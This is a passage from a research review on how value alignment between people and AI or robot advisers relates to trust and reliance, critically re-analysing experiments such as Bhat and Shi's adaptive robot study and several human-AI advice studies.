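Suppose the scan gives an 80 per cent chance of a gunman and the robot advises armour. With a health weight of 0.7, going in directly has an expected cost of .8 × 7 = 5.6, while armour costs 3. That makes d = 2.6 and, with κ set to 1 as in the simulations, p = .93. With a health weight of 0.3, going in directly has an expected cost of 2.4 and armour costs 7, so d = −4.6 and p = .01.

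If trust is .5, the first person would accept the advice with a probability of .97 and the second with a probability of .50. A robot that initially considered these two health weights equally likely would respond very differently to the two possible decisions:

- if the person accepts, the probability that their health weight is 0.7 rises from 50 to 66 per cent;
- if the person refuses, it falls to 7 per cent.

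A refusal is more informative because someone who accepts may just be trusting the robot, whereas the model assumes that someone who refuses has weighed the options. The actual robot uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns probabilities to the whole range of weights from 0 to 1, updates them after every decision, and takes the average as the estimate.

### Two experiments with opposite results

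Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the robot:

- the non-learner kept its own fixed weights and treated the student's as identical;
- the non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict trust and decisions, but still based its advice on its own fixed weights;
- the adaptive learner replaced its own weights with its estimate of the student's.

The two experiments differed in what the robot assumed at the start. In the first, with 30 students, it started from an estimate based on people who had played the game earlier, most of whom cared more about health than about time. In the second, with 24 students, it started by treating every health weight as equally likely.

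The table compares the non-learner with the adaptive learner. The non-adaptive learner's trust scores were close to the non-learner's in both experiments.

| Average score | Good estimate, non-learner | Good estimate, adaptive | No estimate, non-learner | No estimate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider trust (0 to 1) | .73 | .72 | .42 | .65 |
| Muir's questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 60.6 |
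| Decisions that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Reliance intentions (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting to each student did not raise trust on any measure, and it lowered reliance intentions from 4.34 to 3.70 (p = .012). Bhat and Shi had not expected the drop and suggest that small changes in the robot's advice may have made it harder to predict. It could also be due to chance. They tested seven measures, and if the measures were independent and adapting affected none of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30 per cent. Either way, the adaptive robot had little left to learn, because the initial estimate already suited most of the students.

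When the robot started with no estimate, adapting raised scores on Muir's questionnaire by 26 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The questionnaire includes questions about predictability and dependability. Students also intended to rely on the robot more, and their decisions matched its advice about 36 times out of 40 instead of 28. They felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better.

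Their actual performance didn't improve significantly. The researchers calculated it from the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the priorities each student had stated before the mission. A student who put 70 per cent of the weight on health, and finished with 60 per cent of the soldier's health and 40 per cent of the time, would score .7 × 60 + .3 × 40 = 54. The average score was about 6 points higher with the adaptive robot than with the non-learner, roughly a third of a standard deviation. With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. But the result doesn't support the claim in the University of Michigan's press release *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) that adaptation improved team performance as well as trust.

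### Why agreement rose without better performance

In the book chapter, Bhat and colleagues explain that the drone's report usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves. The students made much the same decisions with all three robots, but the adaptive robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

The rise from 28 to 36 matching decisions is therefore poor evidence that students relied on the robot more. A student who ignored the advice would also have agreed more often with a robot that had learned their habits. The slider and questionnaire scores are better evidence of a change in attitude, because students had to form an opinion of the robot to give them. Even so, the scores may partly reflect students hearing their own judgement confirmed about 36 times out of 40. Eder and colleagues found that people trust an assistant more when it agrees with them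 about space exploration, and agreeing about gunmen could well have a similar effect.

It also matters which robots the adaptive robot was compared with. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on the same design, explain that the fixed robots took their weights from the same uninformed starting point. Its average is a health weight of 0.5, which leads to reckless advice despite sounding neutral. With the simulation's penalties, armour is worth using only if the chance of a gunman exceeds (1 − w) / w, where w is the health weight. That threshold is 43 per cent for a weight of 0.7 and 100 per cent for 0.5, so a robot with a weight of 0.5 would advise a soldier to walk in unprotected even if the drone's reading made a gunman inside nearly certain.

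The fixed robots in the game may have been less extreme, since its penalties may have differed from the simulation's and students still made the recommended choice at 28 buildings. But they probably advised more risk than most students wanted. If so, the second experiment mainly shows that people trust a robot more when it stops giving advice they consider dangerous. Such advice would lower anyone's opinion of a robot's competence, whether or not they thought about its values.

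Comparing the two experiments supports this reading. The non-learner that started from other people's average priorities scored 74 on Muir's questionnaire, while the robot that learned each student's priorities from scratch scored 61. The gap could partly reflect differences between the two groups of students, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from matching a priority that nearly everyone shared, and little from personalisation. Bhat and Shi point out that their students were similar to each other and that an average would fit a more diverse group less well. Personalisation might also matter more in tasks where people's priorities are more evenly divided than they were here, where nearly everyone put avoiding being shot ahead of saving time.

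### One group of people, several publications

As far as one can tell, the evidence that adapting raises trust in this task comes from a single group of 24 students, even though several publications report it. The book chapter reports the second experiment again, with the same 24 people and identical averages, so it isn't a replication. The early report covers 12 engineering students and found the same pattern, with the adaptive robot scoring highest on Muir's questionnaire. The researchers were still collecting data at that point, so those 12 students are probably among the 24.

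The chapter also includes a simulation. Bhat and colleagues paired simulated people, who gave different weights to health, with robots that had the same or different weights, and calculated trust at the end of a mission. Mismatched weights lowered trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, a robot with mismatched weights did nearly as well as one with matching weights.

The four situations in the table explain why. For a person with a health weight of 0.7, the advice of a robot that never recommends armour fails only when there is a gunman inside, so it fails 30 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of buildings contain one, and 70 per cent of the time if 70 per cent do. A robot that shares the person's priorities would advise armour where the scan indicates a threat, and would usually be right at either rate.

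When the person and the robot both cared almost exclusively about health, trust was generally low despite their shared values. Such a robot recommends armour whenever there is any appreciable risk. This is sensible in advance, but if threats are rare, the building usually turns out to be empty. The simulated person judges the advice by what was inside and concludes that the robot is overcautious. Real people do this too when they resent carrying an umbrella they didn't need, but they can also recognise that a precaution was reasonable.

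The researchers programmed the simulated people to follow the model's rules for trust, so the results show what the model implies. Only experiments with real people could show whether it describes them accurately. The game had gunmen in 23 of 40 buildings, a fairly high level of risk, and the researchers didn't run a low-risk version, so the claim that misalignment matters less when little is at stake is plausible but untested.

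### Telling wrong priorities from poor skill

The model represents trust as a single number, and a failure lowers it by the same amount whatever the cause. People seem to make finer distinctions when they know why something went wrong. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants carried out a simulated military mission with a human or robotic partner that led the way and warned of danger. When they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

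Participants' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered after it admitted an error, but only the ability ratings recovered after it explained that it had made a choice. Participants responded to human and robotic partners in the same way.

The Michigan students had no such explanation. They knew their goal but not which version of the robot they had or how it weighed health against time. The researchers told them that the drone detected threats and the robot only made recommendations, so weighing the risks was most of the robot's job. A robot that weighed them badly was, in a sense, incompetent. The same ambiguity arises with the mail assistant that refused the thesis extension.

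Bhat and Shi could have learned more about this by asking students whether the robot understood their values or shared their priorities. They never did, though they had students rate their trust after every building and answer questions about trust, reliance intentions and workload after every mission. A student who overruled the robot a few times and then saw it start to recommend armour might have thought that it had learned what mattered to them, or that its information had improved. Either belief would probably have raised their trust rating, but only the first would have involved a change in perceived value alignment.

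Hegemann and colleagues had not yet developed their scale for such judgements, but Siegrist and colleagues' items on shared values were available, and Mehrotra and colleagues had already used them for software advisers. Having students answer a few of those items after each mission would have shown whether they noticed the adaptation.

In a follow-up, the robot could also do its own scanning, and researchers could vary the accuracy of its scans separately from how well its weights match the student's. If changing either one lowered the ratings of both its competence and its priorities, the model's assumption that people experience different values as poor performance would be roughly right.

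## When trust, perceived alignment and reliance come apart

In one of Bhat and Shi's two experiments, people trusted a robot more, and agreed with it more, when it adopted their priorities. In other studies, trust, perceived alignment and reliance did not rise and fall together. People said they would work with a model they only moderately trusted, or changed their opinions most after talking to a chatbot they trusted less. Such results may mean that the three have different causes, but they can also come from a small sample, a task that gives people little reason to take advice, or questions that don't measure what their labels suggest. Few of the experiments measured cognitive trust directly.

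### Similar judgements, moderate trust

Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust*, matched people with the computer model whose judgements most resembled their own. They recruited 100 college-educated people through Prolific and gave them 50 pairs of sentences. For each pair, participants decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" leaves open whether some puppies are chasing a stick.

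Participants answered by picking whichever of five models' answers was closest to their own view. One model answered at random, and the other four ranged from a simple word-frequency program to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Each answer was a set of probabilities, such as 80 per cent "open" and 20 per cent "implied", so participants could choose between a confident and a hesitant version of the same judgement.

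The researchers measured the difference between two answers, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each answer with their average, M:

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of each probability in P multiplied by log₂(P / M). Comparing both answers with their average keeps the result finite even when one model gives zero probability to an outcome and the other does not. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with nothing in common.

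In this invented example, two models differ from the answer a participant picked.

| | Open | Implied | Contradicted | Distance from participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's choice | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | .12 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 0% | .35 |

For model B, the average answer is 60 per cent "open" and 40 per cent "implied". The two KL values are .132 and .117, their mean is .125, and the square root of that is .35. Model B is further from the participant because it leans towards a different conclusion, while model A is just slightly more confident than the participant.

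Kural and colleagues added up the distances over all 50 questions and matched each participant with the nearest model. Participants then reviewed where they and the model had agreed or disagreed, and which had been right. Finally, they answered one question about whether they would collaborate with the model on the task and one about how much they trusted it to make rational decisions. The second question measures cognitive trust directly, though with only a single item.

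Kural and colleagues found that willingness to collaborate averaged 3.88 out of 5 and trust averaged 3.34. The two ratings correlated at only .3 after the researchers removed two outliers. They conclude that people tend to collaborate with models that judge as they do, even when they don't trust those models to the same degree.

The gap between the averages is weak evidence for this because the two questions used different scales. The collaboration question offered verbal options from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", while the trust question asked for a number from 1 to 5, so it is unclear whether "probably yes" is more favourable than a 3. The low correlation is more informative, but answers to single questions contain a lot of random error, which lowers the correlation between them. If each question had a reliability of .60, a true correlation of .50 would show up as .30.

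The study also can't show that similarity made people willing to collaborate, because participants rated only the model that resembled them most. They might have been just as willing to work with a dissimilar model. And the most similar model was usually an accurate one. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than 60 per cent of the answers right, and 94 of the 100 participants matched one of the two best models, which were right 72 per cent of the time.

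The other six participants matched text-davinci-003, which was right only 42 per cent of the time. They gave the highest average rating for collaboration (4.1) and the lowest for trust (2.66), the clearest divergence in the study. Kural and colleagues suggest that people like to work with a model that is as confident as they are, but lose trust in one that is confident when they are unsure. A simpler explanation for the low trust is that these participants had just reviewed the model's many mistakes. The high collaboration rating could easily be due to chance, since it is an average of six people.

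The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the similarity was in judgements about sentences, which may have little to do with values. Later experiments used questions where values matter more, and either had people compare systems that agreed and disagreed with them or randomly assigned people to one or the other.

### Recognised as value-aware but not followed

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhats, robotic heads with projected faces. For each of 21 sets of images, participants chose which of two keywords fitted better. Then both robots announced their choices, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers had used an online survey to pick image sets for which both keywords fitted about equally well, so there was usually no right answer.

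The robots differed only in how they described pictures in a separate task. One, which the researchers call value-aware, named the value it saw in a picture and connected it to human experience, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you. The other commented only on visual features such as pastel colours.

At the end, participants read a definition of value awareness, and 14 of the 17 correctly identified the value-aware robot. If everyone had guessed, 14 or more would have been right in only about 1 in 160 experiments. Participants also rated this robot as more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale). They looked at it more than at the other robot, both when it was describing pictures and when the other robot was, but the difference was significant only during its own descriptions (p = .044).

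However, participants rarely changed their answer when only one robot disagreed with them. They did so 2.83 per cent of the time when it was the value-aware robot and 1.02 per cent when it was the other robot (p = .352). When both robots disagreed, they changed their answer 22.73 per cent of the time.

These percentages correspond to three changed answers out of 106 and one out of 98. An experiment of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as 1 per cent against 9 per cent, and even that assumes that answers from the same person are independent. Pusceddu and colleagues found no preference for the value-aware robot's advice, but they could have missed a moderate one.

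The order of the tasks made an effect even harder to find, because the early trials could only dilute a difference. Participants labelled images before the robots described any pictures, so for at least the first seven of the 21 image sets they could not have known that one robot was more value-aware.

The task also gave people little reason to defer to the robots. If two keywords fit a picture equally well, a robot's preference for the other one doesn't show that the participant made a mistake. Participants took longer to give their final answer when two robots disagreed with them than when only one did. Two dissenting robots may have exerted social pressure or made participants wonder whether they had missed something.

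Pusceddu and colleagues didn't give participants a trust questionnaire. Changed answers measure reliance, and loyalty and gaze are at best indirect signs of trust. Their value-aware robot also talked about values in general and had no information about the participant's own. Recognising it as value-aware is closer to judging value understanding than value manifestation, since a person could recognise that a robot treats parenthood as important without sharing its priorities.

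### Followed more without being seen as similar

Value similarity can also affect how much people rely on an AI when they don't notice it. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave participants dilemmas about allocating kidneys. They randomly assigned participants to receive no AI recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical preferences similar to their own, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar preferences.

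The dissimilar AI had more effect on people's decisions overall. But when people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their minds if it was similar to them. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this second effect to the ethical values the AI displayed in its recommendations rather than to people perceiving it as similar.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, had found the same two results with a different kind of similarity. In their main experiment, 596 people in the United States predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters would want to meet again, or whether a person in a photo was over 21. For each of 50 cases, participants gave an answer, saw a machine's advice and answered again. After each of the first 25 cases, they also learned who had been right.

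The researchers created the advice by taking the correct answers and making some of them wrong. In one version, the errors were on cases that most people find hard. In another, they were on cases that most people find easy, and in a third, they were on random cases. The three versions were equally accurate within each task.

The table shows what happened in an average 100 cases with the two extreme versions.

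| Per 100 cases | Human-like mistakes | Mistakes on easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine disagreed with the first answer | 26 | 57 |
| Person switched to the machine's answer | 11 | 15 |
| Switches as a share of disagreements | 43% | 26% |

The machine with human-like mistakes changed people's answers in a larger share of disagreements, but it disagreed with them less than half as often as the other machine, so the other machine changed more answers in total. A dissimilar adviser can have more influence simply because it disagrees more often. This probably explains the same pattern in the kidney experiment.

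Much of the difference in switching comes from wrong advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the disagreements and estimated that people accepted 34 per cent of wrong advice from the machine with human-like mistakes, but 12 per cent from the one that failed on easy cases. For correct advice, the figures were closer, at 47 and 36 per cent. People can easily reject a machine's claim that a middle-aged man is under 21, but mistakes are harder to notice in cases where people are unsure themselves. Similarity therefore increased over-reliance more than it reduced under-reliance.

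This experiment did measure beliefs close to cognitive trust. Although the versions were equally accurate, people estimated that the machine with human-like mistakes was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the one that failed on easy cases. They also rated it as more useful and more predictable. Perceived competence and willingness to accept opposing advice were therefore both higher for the machine with human-like mistakes, and only its total influence was lower. Whether trust and reliance seem to diverge depends on the measure of reliance.

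Kidney allocation has no correct answers, but people can still find it easier to change their minds in some disagreements with an AI than in others. Suppose a participant cares mostly about how long patients have waited and a little about their age. An AI that weighted these factors almost the same way would disagree only when the participant saw two patients as nearly tied, and the participant could easily switch. An AI that gave most weight to age would also disagree in cases where the participant had a strong preference. People would then switch to the similar AI's choice more often when they disagreed with it, without trusting it more or noticing that it was similar.

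Researchers could test this by having both AIs give the same recommendation against a person's initial decision in some cases, and comparing only those cases. If people still switched more often for the similar AI, its earlier recommendations must have made the difference. Narayanan and colleagues mainly report whether people changed their decisions, and their analysis of how value similarity related to trust was only preliminary.

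### Trusted less but more persuasive

In the chatbot experiment by Eder and colleagues, people trusted an assistant more if it shared their opinion. Prior support for a position correlated at .29 with trust in an assistant that defended it and at −.24 with trust in one that attacked it. The trust score came from a short questionnaire about automation in general, so it covers more than cognitive trust, but the correlations with a separate competence score were similar and only slightly smaller (.23 and −.20).

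Participants also rated a disagreeing assistant as less persuasive, but it changed their opinions more, judging by their answers to four questions about the topic before and after the chat.

Part of the reason is that an assistant has less to change in someone who already agrees with it, just as people can't switch to a machine's answer if they have already given it. But Eder and colleagues point out that only 3 per cent of participants had no room to move further in the direction they already favoured, so the limit of the scale is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

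Random error could explain more of the change, through regression to the mean. Someone with a moderately favourable view of space exploration might give unusually enthusiastic answers the first time and more typical ones ten minutes later. This drift would count as persuasion if the assistant had argued against space exploration, and as resistance if it had argued in favour. Disagreeing assistants would therefore look more persuasive even if their arguments had no effect. A group that answered the questions twice without chatting in between would show how much of the change came from this drift.

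Even if some of the persuasion was real, it wasn't reliance in the usual sense, because participants didn't hand the assistant a decision or accept its advice on a task. A person can find an opponent's argument worth considering without wanting to delegate tasks to that opponent.

The effect on trust also depended on the kind of similarity. In a joint analysis by Eder and colleagues, matching opinions had a standardised effect of .22 on trust, compared with −.07 for matching personalities. Averaging the two kinds of similarity would have hidden this difference.

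### Relying less after seeing an AI's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) changed what people knew about an AI without changing how it behaved. The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the United States, each wrote two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request to their boss for leave. As they typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

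Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values. The researchers had made it by putting 15 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o several times and using its average or most common answers. One part of the chart, for instance, showed how important family, work and religion were to it. There were four groups:

- the baseline group filled in the values questionnaire themselves, then wrote;
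- the chart-only group saw the chart, wrote, and filled in the questionnaire afterwards;
- the questionnaire-and-chart group filled in the questionnaire, saw the chart, then wrote;
- the comparison group filled in the questionnaire, saw a chart that set their answers beside the AI's, then wrote.

Reliance, measured as the share of the final text that came from the AI, was 20.1 per cent lower on average in the three groups that saw a chart than in the baseline group. Most of this difference came from the chart-only group, in which the AI's share was 23.8 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent at baseline. In the other two groups, reliance was only about 13 per cent lower on average than at baseline, and neither difference was statistically significant.

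The chart-only group was also the only one that didn't answer questions about values before writing, so it differed from the baseline group in two ways. Answering fifteen questions about religion, trust and security may have tired people in the other groups or made them impatient, so that they accepted more suggestions. The questionnaire-and-chart group is the fairer comparison with the baseline, because both groups answered the questions and differed only in whether they saw the chart.

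The statistical test also appears to treat the 158 texts from 79 people as independent, since it has 156 degrees of freedom. They probably aren't, because someone who accepts many suggestions in one text is likely to do so in the next. If the AI's share of the text correlated at .5 between a person's two texts, the p-value would rise to about .02, just above the .0167 threshold Gao and colleagues set to correct for multiple tests.

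Among people who saw a chart, those whose answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, as one would expect if value similarity encourages reliance. But Indian participants took 44 per cent of their text from the AI, compared with 18 per cent for Americans, and the analysis didn't adjust for country. If Indian participants' answers were also closer to the AI's, some other difference between the countries could have produced the link between differing answers and lower reliance.

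Gao and colleagues report no measure of trust, and they calculated value similarity from questionnaires without asking participants whether the AI seemed to share their values. It is therefore unclear why the chart would reduce reliance. It might have lowered trust, or it might have reminded people that a story about their mother's cooking should be in their own words. Chart-only participants accepted 7.7 per cent of suggestions, against 8.7 per cent in the baseline group, and the difference wasn't significant, so some of the drop in the AI's share of the text may come from people writing more themselves.

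Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values on the chart, so people who wrote less with the AI were not usually avoiding suggestions that conflicted with their values. If the effect is real, reliance can fall without any change in the system's competence or behaviour. A study that measured only how similar the AI's output was to people's values would not detect this.

### The same decision for different reasons

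An AI can recommend what someone wants to do but give reasons they don't care about, or it can appeal to what they care about but recommend the opposite of what they want to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the recommendation from the reasons. Their 121 participants, from the United States and the UK, filled in a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with two values in conflict, along with replies from three scripted advisers.

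In one dilemma, someone has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows what each adviser told a participant who put caring for others above achievement. It also shows how often people chose each adviser, across all eight dilemmas, when asked whom they would consult about a similar decision.

| Adviser | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
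|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay at home | Friendships last if you don't overstretch yourself | 40% |

People chose the adviser that matched only their reasons significantly more often than either of the other two. Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want a view different from their own, argued from values they hold.

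A simpler explanation for these figures is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser that recommended what they would do themselves. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so people who wanted that option had to split their choices between them. If participants favoured the option that matched their values 60 per cent of the time, the two advisers that recommended it would get 30 per cent each and the third would get 40 per cent, which is very close to the actual figures of 31, 29 and 40.

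The researchers inferred what participants would do from the values questionnaire instead of asking them. Someone who generally puts friends above achievement might still stay at home before an important presentation. The researchers would then have classified the only adviser that agreed with that person as disagreeing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of alignment may not match people's actual decisions.

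Two of the advisers gave the same advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasons. People chose the one that shared their reasons only 1.9 percentage points more often (p = .54), which is little evidence that reasons mattered by themselves. The researchers had also written a fourth reply for each dilemma, which matched neither the decision nor the reasons, but they didn't show it to participants. Including it would have put two advisers on each side and prevented the split.

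Participants then imagined using the same advisers in six new situations, such as responding to an apology, giving to charity or screening job candidates. For each, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act on their behalf. For a separate set of messages from friends, they could have an adviser draft the reply for them to check.

In the new tasks, participants no longer preferred the adviser that matched only their reasons, and no adviser was significantly more popular than another. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that people care more about shared decisions when they give up control. But participants no longer saw any specific advice, so an adviser couldn't gain votes by being the only one to recommend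 a particular option, and that alone would have evened out the choices.

A clearer result is that people turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent of those about drafting and 38 per cent of those about acting. Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, and the difference between them was 26 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 20 to 32). The drafting figure is harder to compare because it involved different situations.

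The advisers' alignment was the same in both cases, so people's willingness to use them depended heavily on how much control the user would keep. In the earlier example, a lecturer might ask the mail assistant how to answer a student who wants an extension, but not let it send the reply. People with stronger priorities in their questionnaire answers were also more likely to refuse either to consult an adviser or to let it draft a message. They may have felt less need for advice because they already knew what mattered to them.

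All the tasks were hypothetical, so these results are about intended reliance. Park and colleagues didn't measure trust, so the refusals could reflect doubts about the AI's competence or values, or a wish to take responsibility for one's own apologies.

Two studies of moral advice suggest that doubts about an AI's values can matter even when people think it is capable. One of them, *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), compared AI and human experts who either advised people on ethical decisions or made the decisions themselves. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than the AI. This directly shows that judgements of competence and morality can differ, although the study compared AI with people rather than one AI system with another.

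*People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four experiments with 2,604 people in total. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected more future disagreement with it than with a human adviser. They seem to have treated one shared decision as weak evidence of shared values. An AI can therefore keep giving someone answers they like without persuading them to let it decide.
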